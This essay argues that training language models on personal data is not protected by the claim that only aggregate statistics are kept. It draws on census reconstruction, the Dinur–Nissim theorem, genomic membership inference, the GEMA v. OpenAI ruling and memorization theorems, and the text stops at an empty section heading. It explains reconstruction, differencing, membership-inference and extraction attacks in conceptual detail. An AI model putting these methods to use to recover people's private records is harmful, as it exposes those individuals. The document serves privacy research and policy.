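# Why aggregate statistical use fails to protect individuals in large language model training

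## The claim that training uses people's data only as statistics

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train it by running it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing includes a great deal about identifiable people, in sources such as news reports, forum posts, court records and contact pages. Developers and some regulators have responded to privacy concerns by claiming that each text makes only a small contribution to the general patterns of language a model learns. They say the model keeps those patterns and not the text, so it exposes nobody in particular.

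The claim resembles an older one in official statistics. Census offices collect a form from every household under a legal promise of confidentiality, and publish counts and averages. For decades they treated aggregation as a large part of the protection, on the view that an aggregate statistic, a number computed from many people's records, reveals little about any one of them. Researchers then showed, first in proofs and later with the published tables of the 2010 US census, that enough accurate aggregate statistics can be used to reconstruct individual records. How far this result applies to language models is an open question, because training a model does not produce published tables of statistics.

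### Census tables and the law of statistical purposes

A census table is a grid of counts. One cell might hold the number of people in California who are male, 26 years old and "White alone", the US Census Bureau's term for people who ticked only White as their race. The counts come from microdata, which are records with one row for each person. Agencies have usually protected tables and microdata differently. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules for 2010. The Bureau first swapped the locations of some households' records. It then released microdata only as a ten percent sample, with some values altered and no area smaller than 100,000 people. The rules required no further changes to tables, and the Bureau published them for areas as small as the census block, the smallest unit on its maps,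 which may have a single resident. Beyond the swapping, the Bureau relied on aggregation for disclosure limitation, which means keeping published figures from revealing individuals.

Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, the census statute, forbids Census Bureau staff to use people's answers for anything except the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. A separate clause forbids any publication from which a reader could identify a particular person's data. An agency can obey the first clause and still violate the second if it uses the answers only to produce statistics but publishes statistics that reveal a particular person's data.

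Under Recital 162 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a statistical purpose implies that the result is aggregate data, not personal data, and that nobody uses it for decisions about a particular person. This can be read as a demanding condition, under which an organization that claims a statistical purpose must make sure that its result really is aggregate. But if it is read as a description, the organization can argue that its result is harmless because its purpose is harmless, which is how the claim about language models works.

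### How training turns text into weights

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are usually longer than a letter but shorter than a word and come from a fixed list of tens of thousands. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied."). A typical program cuts this into eight tokens: M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and the full stop. Each token has a number in the list, and each number stands for a vector, a row of values that the model can calculate with.

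The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes the vectors for a passage and returns, for every token in the list, the probability that it comes next. The model multiplies by billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. These start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program then takes a real passage and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. If the model gives "ller" a probability of 0.02 after "Mia Mü", the penalty is about 3.9 (in natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the penalty. It shifts every weight a little in that direction and goes on to the next passage.

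After training, the developer could delete the training texts and the model would work as before. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token after a user's prompt, picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

This procedure gives the claim real support. Each passage shifts the weights only slightly, and billions of other passages shift them too, so no single text sets a weight. Nobody can open the file and point to where the sentence about Mia Müller is stored. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on copyright law, also cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters has room for 3.6 gigabytes, while training collections run to terabytes, so the model cannot have kept most of the text, at least not word for word. In its strongest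 form, the claim is that the weights amount to an enormous table of averages that records how often one fragment follows others across everybody's writing.

The comparison has two weaknesses that are apparent without any experiment. First, the capacity figure of 3.6 gigabytes limits how much text a model can store to a few thousand books' worth, but it doesn't determine whose text that is. Second, some averages may cover only one person. A model's probabilities depend on the whole passage so far, which may be thousands of tokens long. After "Mü" alone, they draw on every text that mentions a Müller or contains the word *Mühe* (effort). After a full name, a street and the words "phone number", they may draw on a single web page, and an average over one person is that person's record. Census tables have the same weakness wherever a cell contains a count of one.

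### The leave-one-out comparison

Arguing over whether weights "are" statistics is unproductive without a test for when a statistic discloses an individual's information. Abowd and his co-authors take their test from work by Dwork and Naor. Under this test, the leave-one-out comparison, disclosure limitation has to prevent only those inferences about an individual that nobody could have made if that person's record had been left out of the statistics.

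Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where the 2020 census counted 20,463 people and 96.7% of them identified as White alone. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can guess, with 96.7% confidence, that she is White and that her census form says so. The guess reveals nothing from her form, because if she had never answered, the county's figure would have moved by less than 0.005 percentage points and the guess would be the same. Abowd and colleagues believe agencies should not try to prevent such inferences, because the purpose of statistics is to learn about communities.

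Their other example is a census block in Jefferson County, Alabama, which had 16 residents in 2010, twelve Black and four White. Only one set of 16 records is consistent with the block's published tables, and anyone can work it out without access to confidential data. Working back from published aggregates to the records behind them is called reconstruction. One of the 16 records is for a White, non-Hispanic man aged 67 to 69, the only man of that age on the block. Somebody who already knows his name, address, sex and age can match him to this record, a step known as reidentification, and learn the race and ethnicity in the record that the Bureau used. This inference depends on his having answered the census. Without his record, the tables would show no man of that age, and a guess based on his neighbors would be that he is Black. The authors point out that the same method could reveal more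 sensitive facts, such as whether someone was in a same-sex marriage or had an adopted child.

Let *D* be the full set of records, *D*₋ᵢ the same set without person *i*, and *M* the computation whose result an agency or developer releases. The concern is what an observer can infer about person *i* from *M*(*D*) but could not infer, or could infer only with less confidence, from *M*(*D*₋ᵢ). Differential privacy guarantees a limit on this difference by mathematically bounding how much one record can change the probability of any output.

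The comparison works person by person, because an average success rate can hide the people the comparison is meant to find. Abowd and his co-authors imagine a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. An observer who always guesses the majority race is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident, so a correct guess about that person has to come from something other than information about the neighbors. An exact comparison would require removing each American in turn, recomputing the tables and repeating the attack. Abowd and his co-authors call this computationally intractable and use guesses based on the neighborhood instead.

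For a language model, the comparison means training once with a person's text and once without it. If both models continue "Mia Müller lives in" with "Germany", the answer comes from a pattern in names, to which she contributed next to nothing. If only the model trained on her text continues with her street address, the address came from her text. Memorization, in this sense, is information in a model about a particular training text beyond what general patterns explain. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized text. A model may hold memorized text that nobody has yet extracted, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In census reconstruction, an attacker solves for records that fit many published numbers at once, whereas in extraction the attacker gets the model to write out the record.

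Web training data is not fully comparable to a census. A census has one row per person, while facts about one person may appear in dozens of web documents written by other people, so leaving out a single document often does not leave out the person.

### Authorities that accepted the claim

According to the Hamburg Commissioner, Denmark's data protection authority reasoned in guidelines of October 2023 that an AI model is only the result of processing personal data and contains none itself. The authority compared the model to a statistical report, which it said is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures.

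The Hamburg Commissioner went further in July 2024, stating that "no personal data is stored in LLMs". The Commissioner reasons that tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" identify nobody, and that the weights record only that one tends to follow the other. The EU's Court of Justice had found personal data in things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, but the Commissioner argues that those point to a particular person or that person's property, while tokens and their mathematical relations do not. On this view, storing a model on a server falls outside data protection law. People can demand correction or erasure of data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model. A company that uses a model is not at fault if the developer trained it unlawfully.

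Text relates to a person through its sequence of tokens, and the model's weights determine which sequences are likely. The argument from tokens considers each token separately. By the same reasoning, a telephone directory would contain no telephone numbers, because every digit in it also appears in thousands of other entries.

The Commissioner responds differently to the evidence of extraction, arguing that output matching a training text might be coincidence, that attacks take skill and time, and that German law may prohibit some of them. Checking a result also requires the training data, which developers rarely release. The paper acknowledges that one research team put the cost of its queries at only $200, but replies that this figure leaves out the experts and the nine terabytes of text they needed for comparison. These points concern how easily a text can be extracted rather than whether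 the model contains it, and the Commissioner does advise organizations to install safeguards against extraction.

OpenAI has defended this claim in court. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued it in Munich over nine song lyrics. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI argued that its model is not a database and does not store or copy specific training data. It said the parameters reflect the relationships and patterns the model learned among all tokens in the training set. OpenAI also told the court that it could not entirely rule out the model outputting training texts, because nobody can undo a training run. These statements are consistent only if "store" means keeping a file in a place where it can be found.

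Outside court, the company has said that "memorization is a rare failure of the training process," thereby conceding that training sometimes keeps more than patterns. The privacy consultant Ted quotes this statement in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* and rejects it, arguing that all but the most basic models memorize by default. The post reports no measurements of its own, but the disagreement is partly about how often models memorize, which experiments can settle.

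### Authorities that rejected it

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that no one may assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it. That information can still relate to a person even if it is encoded or the parameters represent statistical relationships.

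The Board left regulators to decide case by case whether a model counts as personal data. To establish that its model does not, a developer has to show that the likelihood of anyone obtaining training subjects' personal data from it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or, intentionally or not, through queries. (The Board uses "extraction" mainly to mean deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of prompts, which is narrower than the usual sense.) The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model on the open internet needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's own staff can reach. If the developer succeeds and running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the original training was unlawful.

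The opinion requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", which may be its most consequential phrase, because it means that a low average is not enough. A developer who shows that a model reproduces one training text in a million has described the model but said very little about the person who wrote that text. The EDPB does not describe its standard as a leave-one-out comparison, but both apply to the most exposed individual.

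The Munich court reached its decision under copyright law on 11 November 2025. Both sides agreed that the nine lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and received recognizable lyrics. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked this output. To show that a user can steer a model into producing almost anything, it built a riddle of thirteen small tasks whose combined answers produced lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because GEMA had needed only simple questions to get the lyrics. They also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

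LG München I defined memorization as what happens when training does more than take information from a text and the finished parameters contain the full text. It held that a text fixed only in probability values is still a copy. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and some image files spread a picture's information throughout the file. The court saw no need to locate the lyrics in the weights, or to choose between "storing" and OpenAI's term "reflecting", because the model produced the lyrics on simple request. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the legal exception for text and data mining covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but that the court did not extend it to training itself.

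The ruling is not final. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court. Critics dispute its central inference. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court relied on small fragments, in one instance a chorus of 25 words, and that a model's potential to reproduce a work does not show that it stores the work in a relevant sense. The objection has some force in copyright law, where the meaning of "copy" is in dispute. It matters less for privacy, because a person whose address a chatbot reveals to strangers is no better protected if the address was spread across many parameters.

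For privacy, the more serious limit of the case is that it concerned popular lyrics, which appear on many websites, and the court suspected that repetition was the main cause of memorization. The judgment is good evidence that weights can hold a particular text, but much weaker evidence that they hold a page about a private individual that appeared online once.

### What changed in 2026

On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ordered the maker of a music-generating model to stop copying five pieces of music, and the chorus of a sixth, in the United States for training (LG München I, 2026). The order concerns copying for training, which is a separate matter from what remains in the weights.

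Legislation could bring a bigger change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. One amendment redefined personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organization with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organization could do so. A company running another firm's model, with no access to the training data, could then have argued that the weights were not personal data in its hands, regardless of what a skilled attacker might extract from them.

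The member states did not accept this. Their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The position would make AI training easier in other ways, which the privacy group noyb attacked in *AI* (2026) as "massive loopholes for AI". The current definition stays in force until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a final text, and a developer who calls a model anonymous must be able to show that it is anonymous for every person in the training data.

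## Proofs that accurate aggregates reveal individual records

Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn 50,000 on average. One person leaves, and the next report gives an average of 48,000 for the other nine. The ten salaries total 500,000 and the nine total 432,000, so if nobody else's pay changed, the person who left earned 68,000. Neither average reveals a salary by itself. Finding one person's record by subtracting one aggregate from another is called differencing.

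Agencies often withhold counts below some minimum, such as five, to protect people in small groups. Differencing, which means subtracting one count from another, gets around this rule. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter on data privacy, gives the example of an employer who asks a health insurer how many employees who joined before 10 December have lupus, and then how many who joined before 11 December have it. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person started on 10 December, the employer learns that this person has lupus, although both counts are far above the minimum. A running total that the insurer updates every day would contain the same figures, even if nobody planned the two questions.

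### Published figures as equations

Subtraction is a simple case of a more general method, which treats every published figure as an equation about the unknown records. Let four people each hold a secret that is either 0 or 1, and let an agency publish three sums:

x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₂ + x₃ = 2

x₃ + x₄ = 1

The second sum can be 2 only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The first then forces x₁ to be 0, and the third forces x₄ to be 0. Of the 16 possible databases, only 0, 1, 1, 0 fits.

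If each sum may be off by up to 1, the first and third figures no longer rule anything out, because two secrets always add up to 0, 1 or 2. The second figure still shows that x₂ and x₃ are not both 0, but twelve of the 16 databases now fit, so an attacker can't be certain of anybody's secret.

Ordinary tables supply equations of this kind. In a toy census from *What is Aggregate?*, a block has three male residents with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 34. If ages run from 0 to 122, there are 317,750 possible combinations of three ages. The median reduces them to 2,883, and adding the mean leaves 31. If the agency also published that two of the three are Black and that those two have a mean age of 28, the only combination left would be 26, 30 and 46. Solving thousands of such equations at once could take impossibly long in the worst case, but general-purpose solvers often manage it in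 practice, so computational difficulty gives little protection.

### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

In the four-person example, errors of 1 were enough to hide everyone. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error a database of *n* people needs. Each person again has a secret 0 or 1. The attacker knows other facts about these people, such as age and address, and so can tell whose secrets are included in each sum. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) state the theorem in two forms in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

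In the first form, the agency publishes the sum of the secrets for every possible group of people, and each answer is within *E* of the truth. The attacker picks any database consistent with all the answers. At least one exists, because the true database is consistent. The theorem guarantees that the attacker's choice is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

To prove this, suppose *k* people have a true secret of 1 but a 0 in the attacker's database. The agency has published a sum for this group. The true sum is *k*, and the sum in the attacker's database is 0. Both are within *E* of the published answer, so they are at most 2*E* apart, and *k* is at most 2*E*. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have a true secret of 0 but a 1 in the attacker's database, so the attacker makes at most 4*E* mistakes in total. The attacker doesn't need to know which two groups the proof uses, because the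 agency has published sums for all groups.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 secrets right, compared with about 500 by random guessing. To keep the attacker below 60% accuracy, at least one answer would have to be off by a tenth of the number of people, an error that *What is Aggregate?* considers too large for most uses. The theorem guarantees nothing for the four people above, because it allows four mistakes when *E* = 1.

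The first form requires impractically many sums, since a thousand people can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, a number with 302 digits. The second form needs only a modest multiple of *n* sums, over randomly chosen groups, but the answers have to be more accurate.

Suppose a candidate database is wrong about *m* people. A random group will include about half of them, and errors in opposite directions will partly cancel, often leaving the group's sum off by around √*m* or more. If that difference exceeds 2*E*, the published sum rules out the candidate. A candidate can therefore match many random sums to within *E* only if *m* is at most some constant times *E*². When *E* is well below √*n*, that is a small share of the database, so any candidate that matches the sums is right about nearly everyone.

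The proof in *What is Aggregate?* uses 20*n* random sums. Each has at least a one in ten chance of eliminating a given bad candidate, so the chance that none of them eliminates it is at most 2⁻²ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ candidates, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Dwork, Smith and colleagues report in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that far fewer random sums, about 1.1*n*, are enough.

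Checking every candidate would take far too long, but the attacker can instead use linear programming, a standard, fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The attacker lets each secret be any number between 0 and 1, finds values that fit the sums, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues also describe a set of 2*n* sums designed for an even faster attack, which recovers all but 16*E*² of the secrets. For a million people and errors of up to 50, this attack uses two million sums and gets at most 40,000 secrets wrong, or 4%.

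The √*n* threshold matters in practice because it is about the size of the sampling error already present in a database's counts when the people in it are a random sample of a larger population. Noise well below this level adds very little error to researchers' estimates for that population, but it also gives very little protection once the agency has answered enough questions. In a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000, or a tenth of a percent. In a census block with 16 residents, it is four, or a quarter of the block, so noise on this scale distorts local figures much more than national ones.

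### Why being an aggregate is not enough

In a textbook, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth summarize these results as the fundamental law of information recovery, which states that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Safety depends on how many figures an agency releases and how accurate they are, not on whether each figure is an aggregate. In the second form of the theorem, the sums together reveal almost every secret, even though each covers a random group of about half the database and none singles out a person. Denmark's data protection authority relied on that property when it compared AI models to statistical reports, but the theorem shows that the property can't establish that a report is safe.

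Reconstruction also fails the leave-one-out comparison. The Dinur–Nissim attack works for any set of secrets, even one decided by coin flips. An attacker can't predict a person's coin flip from other people's records, so they must have learned it from a sum that included that person's own record.

An agency therefore has to limit either the number of answers or their accuracy. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim describe the choice as either keeping the number of queries well below the number of records or adding substantial noise. They note that the first option becomes more realistic as databases grow. Differential privacy, which came out of this research, is a way to calibrate that noise.

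### How far the proofs reach

Agencies publish tables that cross one attribute with others, such as disability by age and sex, rather than sums over random groups. Dwork and colleagues report a proof by Kasiviswanathan and co-authors that such tables can also allow reconstruction, once the total number of published statistics exceeds the number of people by a constant factor. Crossing the secret attribute with every pair of 100 yes-or-no attributes already gives 4,950 tables.

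The result extends to some fitted models. A logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by choosing one coefficient for each known attribute to minimize the total penalty for wrong predictions. At the minimum, for each yes-or-no attribute, the number of people who have both the attribute and the outcome equals the sum of the model's predicted probabilities for everyone with the attribute. An attacker who knows the coefficients and everyone's attributes can calculate this sum and so learn the exact number. The proof doesn't transfer directly to language models. Their training minimizes a similar penalty but normally stops short of an exact minimum, and an attacker rarely knows the rest of the training data.

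Some statistics are easier to protect. Cohen and colleagues give the examples of histograms and threshold counts, such as the number of people over 40, which an agency can release under differential privacy with errors well below √*n*. The basic proof assumes that the attacker knows everything about everyone except the secrets, but Cohen and colleagues write that this assumption can be largely relaxed. A few badly wrong answers don't help the agency much, since an efficient attack still works if three quarters of the answers are accurate.

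Only testing can show whether an attack works on a particular system. Researchers succeeded against Diffix, a family of commercial database systems designed to block reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. The largest test used the published tables of the 2010 US census.

Reconstruction can also fail when errors are only a little above the theorem's threshold. Suppose an agency draws a random fifth of its records and computes every figure from those. For 20*n* sums, the errors are only slightly larger than √*n*, yet an attacker has to guess the secrets of the other four fifths and gets about half of them wrong, or 40% of the whole database. This hardly amounts to privacy, though, because the figures may reveal everything about the people in the sample.

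### Membership inference from averages

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn only whether a particular person's record is in the data. That alone can be sensitive, as with the patient records of an abortion clinic, an example Dwork and colleagues mention. The attack puts the leave-one-out comparison into practice.

The best-known case comes from genetics. To find variants linked to a disease, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. They used to publish how common each variant was in each group. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, started from the forensic problem of how to tell whether a known person's DNA is in a mixture from many people.

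Everyone has two copies of most positions, so the frequency of a variant within one person, *Y*, is 0, 0.5 or 1. Homer and colleagues compare *Y* with the frequency in the mixture, *M*, and with the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, *Pop*. For each position they compute

*D* = |*Y* − *Pop*| − |*Y* − *M*|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. For someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, *D* should average about zero. A contributor has pulled the mixture slightly toward their own values, so their average is above zero.

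One person has little effect on a variant's frequency in a study at any single genetic position. Suppose half the copies in the population carry a variant, and one of a study's 1,000 participants has two copies of it. That person raises the study's frequency by about 0.0005, while chance differences between groups of this size are around 0.011, more than twenty times as large. But over many independent positions, the person's effects add up in proportion to the number of positions, while the chance differences grow only in proportion to its square root. Over 10,000 such positions, the person's total effect is more than four times the chance variation.

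In simulations with the genotypes of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect somebody who supplied between a tenth and a thousandth of the mixture. In every laboratory mixture of real DNA from more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors with no false positives, including those who supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, close relatives of a contributor also tested positive, so a parent's or child's DNA can be enough to reveal that somebody is in the data. The experiments used physical mixtures, but the calculation needs only frequencies, and Homer and colleagues concluded that publishing summary statistics doesn't hide who took part in a study.

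Dwork and colleagues describe later proofs that, under fairly general conditions, an attacker can trace some members of a dataset even from noisy averages. If the averages are about as accurate as those computed from a random fifth of the records, the attacker can trace about a fifth of the members.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept many of these statistics in public databases. NIH (2008) reported removing the files from public view on 25 August, four days before the paper was published. Researchers then had to apply for access. A decade later, NIH largely reversed the decision. Under the new rules, summarized in UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018), the institution that submits a study decides whether it is sensitive, and only sensitive studies still require an application. NIH's *GSR update FAQs* confirm that the results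 of most studies can be open to everyone.

NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* states that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study in this way, except in research demonstrating that it was possible. The agency judged the risk to be low except in studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatizing traits. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence, because someone who downloads a public table and runs the test at home leaves no trace. A better reason to consider the risk low is that the attacker must already have the target's detailed genotype. In draft rules published for comment in December 2025, NIH (2025) still treated genomic summary results as data that typically need no access controls.

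### Attacks on small sets of figures

The efficient Dinur–Nissim attack needs more figures than there are people, and many publications contain far fewer. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested whether a small set is safe. They used person-level records that the Census Bureau had already altered for privacy and drew groups of at least 454 people from ten large census blocks. For each group, they released one randomly chosen count for every four people. The attacker tried to learn whether a target was recorded as Hispanic. Mao and colleagues had replaced these answers with coin flips, so the attacker could not infer them from age or race.

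The attack first uses a solver to find a set of records that fits all the published counts. The solver then searches for another such set in which the target has a different value. If none exists, the first value is certain. Otherwise, the attacker generates 20,000 artificial datasets that include the target, computes the same counts for each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the target's value from the counts.

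Given one person recorded as Hispanic and one who was not, the attack ranked the pair correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best earlier reconstruction attack. It was much more reliable for the most exposed people. When Mao and colleagues set it to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 people without the attribute, it still found 14% of those who had it. That fell to 6% when people whose value the solver could prove were excluded. Adding noise to the counts made the attack less accurate, and releasing more counts made it more accurate. A version that inferred membership ranked pairs correctly 85% of the time.

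Releasing fewer figures than there are people therefore makes full reconstruction harder but leaves a minority badly exposed. The attacker in the test had considerable help, however. They knew the target's age, sex and race, knew that nobody else in the group shared all three, and could build the artificial datasets from the records of the other 90% of the same block. Someone with less information would probably do worse, although a neighbor or employer may well know a person's age, sex and race.

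## Why a model that learns general patterns also stores individual records

A statistical agency chooses which counts to publish and can publish fewer, but nobody chooses what a language model stores. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a penalty for poor predictions, and the weights end up storing whatever helps to lower it, which for most texts is general patterns. When no pattern predicts a text, the only way to lower its penalty is to store something about that particular text.

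### What lowers the training loss

The total penalty, usually called the training loss, is a sum with one term for each of the *N* training texts:

L(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and ℓᵢ(θ) is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of text *i*. Learning a general pattern lowers many of these terms at once. If learning a common phrase lowers ℓᵢ(θ) by 0.01 for each of ten million texts, the loss falls by 100,000.

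A phone number may appear on only one page in the training data. The model can use general patterns to predict that digits are coming, and it may be able to infer the area code from the town's name. If the other seven digits are random, patterns can't do better than giving each a probability of 1/10, which adds about 2.3 per digit to the sum, or 16 in all. A model that has stored the number can reduce that 16 to nearly zero. This reduction is tiny compared with 100,000, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn the phrase. But storing the number still lowers the sum, the seven digits take up only about 23 bits, and the sum includes no penalty for storage.

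The training signal is also strongest where the model predicts worst. The model gives every possible token a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.9 for an unpredictable digit, where *p* is 0.1, and 0.01 for a token with a *p* of 0.99. A single update may still be too small to store the number in the weights, and training on later passages may undo it.

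All this concerns how a model performs on the texts it trained on, but developers care about how it performs on new ones. If stored records didn't help with new texts, better training methods could in principle remove them without hurting that performance.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that preventing a model from memorizing individual records makes it less accurate. His model treats data as a mixture of many groups, such as the species in a collection of bird photographs, with a few common groups and a long tail of rare ones. A learner sees *n* labeled examples and then has to label new ones. Many groups will appear exactly once among the *n* examples. If that single example's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the learner must either memorize it or risk mislabeling the whole group.

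How much memorizing helps depends on how common the group is. If the group makes up about one *n*th of all data, new members will keep appearing, and memorizing the label lowers the error rate by about 1/*n*. If the group is far rarer, the gain is negligible. One example looks the same in either case, so the learner can't reliably memorize the useful examples without also memorizing the useless ones. On the web, a page about a new town councillor, whom many later texts will mention, may look just like a page about a private citizen whom nobody will mention again.

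In the simplest version, with correct labels, Feldman proves that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that has supplied exactly one example. He works this out for 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Each lone example that the learner fails to fit then costs about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the examples are alone in their group, and a learner that doesn't fit them adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. The lowest possible error rate in this setting is about 15%.

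Feldman measures label memorization by taking the probability that a model trained on all the data gives example *i* its label, then subtracting the same probability for a model trained without example *i*. A large difference, such as 0.5, counts as memorization.

The argument assumes that the learner has no advance information about which groups are common, that the lone labels can't be inferred from other data, and that fitting one example improves accuracy on the rest of its group. These assumptions seem reasonable for names, dates and other facts that follow no rule. Some experimental evidence also supports the argument. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing memorized images from standard training sets made the resulting models significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reported the first such test on language tasks, and a survey,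 *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites those results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that stored rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

A label is only a small part of a record, though, so a model that has memorized the label "kingfisher" for one unusual photograph has stored very little of the photograph.

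### The theorem of Brown and colleagues

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of their tasks, each example is a list of yes-or-no features, and the learner has to identify which group it belongs to. Each group has fixed values for a small share of the features, which might be a few hundred out of 10,000, and the rest are set by coin flip. A learner with many examples from a group could identify the features that never vary and discard the rest. A learner with only one example can't tell the fixed features from the random ones, so it has to store a large part of both.

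Their other task is a simplified form of language modeling. Each group has its own string of *d* random bits. A training example consists of the group's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly containing errors. The model later receives the name with another beginning, and has to predict the next bit. Since the question may concern any position, a learner that has seen one example needs all of it. For the version without errors, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner whose error rate is within a small ε of the lowest possible must store at least

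(*d* + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits about a lone example, where h(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). (This ε is an error margin and has nothing to do with differential privacy.) The first factor is the average length of an example. For strings of 1,000 bits and an ε of 1%, the learner has to store about 430 of an average 500 bits.

The general theorem covers *n* examples of *d* bits each. Any learner that comes close enough to the lowest possible error must produce a model with

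I(X; M | P) ≥ *c* × *n* × *d*

for some constant *c*. X is the training data, M is the model and P is a full description of the groups. The left side is the number of bits that an observer who already knows P could still learn about the data from the model. Such an observer knows everything relevant to the task, so what remains is accidental detail, such as the coin-flip features or the errors in the strings. The theorem holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model.

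The result rests on several assumptions. One is that the groups are independent, so nothing the learner finds out about one helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker results to hold without it. The result also depends on how much data there is relative to the number of groups. If there are as many examples as groups, and all groups are equally common, about 37% of the examples are alone in their group. With many times more data, lone examples disappear and the guarantee weakens.

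In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly the need to memorize falls as a group gains examples. They studied groups whose points form bell-shaped clusters in *d* dimensions, which resemble the vectors inside a neural network more than lists of yes-or-no features do. A learner with *n* examples from such a group must store about *d*/*n* bits of irrelevant detail, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, so it must store a tenth as much with ten examples as with one. In the yes-or-no task, each further example cuts the requirement to about a quarter of what it was. They argue that language models face many small problems of the clustered kind, because a model classifies contexts by the next token and represents similar contexts by nearby vectors, and a large share of natural text falls into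 clusters with few examples.

Most private individuals probably belong to such sparse clusters. However, more pages about a person don't necessarily protect them, because the memorization measured in these theorems includes only information beyond the underlying pattern. If ten pages give the same home address, the address becomes part of the pattern. The required memorization falls, but the person is no safer, because the model can keep the address even if it doesn't retain each page's wording.

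Nobody has shown that real language models come close to the lowest possible error, or that natural text divides into independent groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets. A developer could also accept worse predictions on rare topics so that the model stores less. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about what any particular model has stored, but they do refute the general claim that a system that learns patterns well does not need to keep individual records.

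### Whether a model is too small to hold its training data

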